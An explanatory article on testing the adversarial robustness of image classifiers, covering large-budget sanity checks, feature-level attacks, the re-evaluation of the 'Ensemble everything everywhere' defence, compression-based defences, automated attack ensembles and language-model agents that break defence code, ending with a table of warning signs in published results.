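With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier without randomness gives that grey image one label, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed the share of images in one class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. An attack that leaves accuracy above that limit has failed, and a good attack should bring accuracy to about zero.

The ballot classifiers failed this test because some accuracy remained even when Mahmood and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation. Hyperprior showed the same problem at a smaller budget, where it still had 77.84% accuracy after 400 PGD steps at 16/255.

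Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Räber and colleagues argue that if large-budget attacks defeat a model, its accuracy at small budgets is more likely to be genuine. But the networks trained with logit squeezing also passed, although they were less robust at the usual budget than they first appeared.

### Attack the matched features

Feature matching trains one layer to produce similar features across the chosen views, so an attacker should look for perturbations that change that layer's features. The obvious attack, maximising the distance between the features of the clean and perturbed images, can use the whole perturbation budget on changes that don't affect the prediction. Suppose the label depends only on whether the first feature is positive. That feature is 3, and the attacker can either lower it by 4 or raise the second feature by 10. Lowering the first feature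 would change the label, but the attack would raise the second because that moves the features further.

Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, give the attack a better direction. They train a small classifier *c* on the features *g_l* at an intermediate layer, leaving the defended network unchanged, and then look for a perturbation that fools this classifier:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{CE}\big(c(g_l(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

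The resulting image then goes through the complete network. Yu and colleagues ran this attack for 100 steps against seven networks that their designers had presented as robust, including one trained with the class-separation loss of Mustafa and colleagues. Adversarial samples aimed at an early layer often changed the final prediction too. The full method of Yu and colleagues combines these intermediate losses with other techniques for strengthening PGD.

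When a defence matches features or logits at a single point, a flat loss at the output does not mean that the earlier features are stable. An attack that starts from those features may avoid the part of the network that hides the gradient. A tester should attack the matched layer and at least one layer on either side of it.

### Test the attack on a problem with a known answer

Accuracy that remains high after all this could still be due to a weak attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to check. The tester replaces the network's final layer with a new two-class layer, trained so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial sample within the budget. The tester then runs the original attack on the modified network, and any failure to find an adversarial sample is due to the attack.

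One published attack, which had not frozen some of the network's layers properly, found these samples for only 4% of images. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 100%. A low score is enough to reject an evaluation without inventing a better attack, but some flawed evaluations also passed, so a high score does not prove that the attack is good enough.

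### Ensemble everything everywhere

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, shows how these steps work together and why AutoAttack alone is not enough. The defence needs no adversarial training. It stacks several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions as the network's input, then combines the predictions of small classifiers at several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255, close to or above the best known results.

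An operation called CrossMax combines the predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all that class's scores. A class's final score is its third-highest value across the layers. The table shows a smaller example, with three layers and two classes, that uses the second-highest value instead.

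| Layer | Logits for A and B | After subtracting the layer's highest logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 | 0 and −2 |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | 0 and −3 |
| 3 | 0 and 9 | −9 and 0 |

The highest remaining score is 0 for both classes, so the second subtraction changes nothing. The second-highest values are 0 for A and −2 for B, so A wins. Averaging the original logits would give 3 for A and 4.3 for B, so B would win because of a single badly fooled layer.

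CrossMax makes it harder for one layer to dominate the result, but it also discards gradient information. In this example, B's score of −2 comes from layer 1, and a tiny change in layer 2 changes neither class's score. The gradient therefore carries no information about layer 2, even if flipping that layer would be the easiest way to change the prediction. An average would include every layer in the gradient.

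Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and found clear signs of gradient masking. The loss around an image had many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the defence's random choices. In the test with a new final layer, where adversarial samples are guaranteed to exist, the original attack found only 60% of them.

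They then improved the attack in stages, using only known techniques:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with averaging instead of CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further averaging, a logit loss and other small changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |
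| Best of this attack and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax in the attacker's copy of the model had the largest single effect on CIFAR-10. Averaging more gradients per step kept lowering accuracy up to about 100 gradients, five times as many as AutoAttack's randomised version uses.

These figures come from only 100 test images, so the final CIFAR-10 accuracy could easily be three points higher or lower. Either way, it is about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. On CIFAR-100, where that strategy would score 1%, some robustness seems to remain, but 13.6% is below the 18.95% that Croce and Hein measured for an early adversarially trained network. Zhang and colleagues could not test the strongest models in the original paper, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

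Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also pointed out that attacks on their network produced recognisable pictures, as often happens with robust networks. For example, an attack with an unlimited budget that targeted the class "cat" produced cat-like features. The re-evaluation shows that a network can produce such images with almost no robustness, so the interpretable adversarial images from AKOrN are also weak evidence of robustness.

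The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget, which made the defence look worse than it was. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. They now recommend saving the adversarial images to disk and using a separate program to classify them and check their distance from the originals. This check takes little work, and every evaluation should include it.

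### A defence that held up better

Some of the image compressors that Räber and colleagues tested were much harder to break than Hyperprior. The best results came from compressors that fill in realistic detail when they rebuild an image. For example, a compressor may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and then generate a plausible replacement. This process could replace the perturbation with new detail while keeping the image similar to the photographs used to train the classifier.

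One compressor, CRDR, has a setting for realism. With realism set high, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifying its output had 35.88% accuracy under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. Räber and colleagues then tried several adaptive attacks, including the imitation network that had broken Hyperprior. The strongest, which computed gradients at a different realism setting, lowered accuracy only to 34.50%. The researchers concluded that realism makes the defence robust and that the effect does not come from gradient masking.

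Increasing the number of attack steps reduced accuracy far more than the adaptive attacks did. The next table shows accuracy on 5,000 images, on which the defended network had 62.02% clean accuracy.

| PGD steps | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 19.94% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% |

At 4/255, accuracy seems to level off at about 19%, which is respectable for a classifier trained without adversarial samples. With the low-realism setting, accuracy was only 7.68% after the same 400 steps, so realism seems to help. At 8/255, accuracy was still falling at the end of the test.

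The ten-step attack is weak enough to make CRDR look more robust than adversarial training. CRDR kept 35.88% accuracy under ten steps at 4/255, slightly more than the 33.20% that Räber and colleagues list for an adversarially trained ImageNet network. But an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the same group kept 27.6% under full AutoAttack in tests by Croce and Hein, and CRDR fell well below that under 400 steps of PGD alone.

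The main adaptive attacks on CRDR used only ten steps, and nobody appears to have run them for 400. The loss around an image was much rougher with CRDR than without it, which suggests some masking. The 19.22% is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack may well lower it. CRDR also reduced robust accuracy when Räber and colleagues put it in front of the strongest networks on RobustBench, so it doesn't seem to add anything to adversarial training.

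### How much of the testing software can do

Software can choose good combinations of standard attacks. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, start with an empty list and repeatedly add the attack that makes the model misclassify the most additional images per step of computation. They built two lists this way and ran them on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The lists matched or beat AutoAttack and another automatic method on all but one defence. On 29 defences, they gave a lower robust accuracy than any previously known.

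Adapting an attack to an unfamiliar defence is harder to automate. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this could not be automated, but language models have since made some progress. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave language-model agents the code of 75 defence implementations and asked them to produce adversarial images. Of the 75 implementations, 51 were real research code and 24 were simplified versions written as exercises. A defence counted as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half its clean accuracy.

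The agent worked through four stages in the same order as a human evaluation. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations passed each stage when the agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the study's first version.

| Stage | Implementations |
|---|---|
| Run the complete defence on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Succeed with a single-step attack | 13 |
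| Succeed with a multi-step attack | 11 |

Most failures happened before the agents had a gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. When a gradient existed but was misleading, the agents never found the right fix.

In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. These are the latest scores available, but the models date from 2025. Newer models are much better at long programming tasks, so current agents would probably break more of the real implementations.

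The first version put the price at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so builders have little reason not to try an agent before publishing a claim. A successful attack is easy to verify and disproves the claim, but a failed one provides very little evidence of robustness, since the agent may have been unable to run the code. Builders can make the test more informative by releasing a single differentiable function from pixels to logits.

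Another approach is to screen for problems before running compute-intensive attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines more than 50 attacks with two quick checks, one for gradient masking and one for general robustness. According to the paper, the screening detects 92% of 12 known masking cases. But Talluri chose the threshold to reach that rate on those same cases, so the figure does not show how well the screening would work on a new defence.

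One part of the masking check, oddly, raises an alarm when the average size of the loss gradient is above 0.1, so it would miss a saturated network, whose gradients are close to zero. Talluri combines this signal with two others, but the software reports masking only when at least two of the three agree. The gradient check also flagged the fast adversarially trained network of Wong and colleagues, which looks sound in AutoAttack's results because the gradient attacks on it agree closely and Square Attack is clearly weaker.

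The general check, called the Robustness Diagnostic Index, uses only clean images:

$$\mathrm{RDI}=\frac{d_{\text{between}}-d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

Here *d*_between is the average distance between the feature centres of different classes, and *d*_within is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its own class. On ten adversarially trained networks, the index gave a robustness ranking similar to AutoAttack's in about a thirtieth of the time.

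For feature-matching defences, however, this index could be badly misleading. The class-separation loss of Mustafa and colleagues raises it directly, yet AutoAttack broke their network almost completely. The index is measured on clean features, so it can't show how far an attack moves them. Builders of such defences should ignore it and spend the time on a stronger attack.

### Warning signs in a published results table

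A reader can often spot signs of a doubtful claim without running any code. None of these signs proves that a defence is broken, but each is a reason to run a specific further test.

| What the results show | Likely problem | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under plain PGD | The attacks ignored part of the defence, or AutoAttack ran with the wrong settings | Both attacks on the complete pipeline |
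| Robust accuracy is almost equal to clean accuracy | The perturbation never reached the classifier, or the gradient was useless | A comparison with random noise in place of the gradient |
| Accuracy is much higher under cross-entropy attacks than under logit attacks | Saturation | Results for the logit attack, with the cross-entropy figure set aside |
| Accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps | The attack was too short | More steps, several step sizes and restarts |
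| A very large step size works best | Misleading gradients | Gradient-free and transfer attacks |
| Square Attack or a transfer attack beats the direct attack | Gradient masking | A smoother copy of the defence as the source of the attack |
| Accuracy stays above the share of the largest class at a budget of 128/255 | A failed attack | A repaired attack before any other result |
| A randomised defence has results with only one gradient per step | Noise in the gradient | Averages over 20, 100 and more gradients |
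| AutoAttack is the only strong test of an unusual architecture | No attack fits the defence | An adaptive attack, including one on the intermediate features |
| The paper gives only separate results for each attack | Overstated robustness | The share of images that survive every attack |
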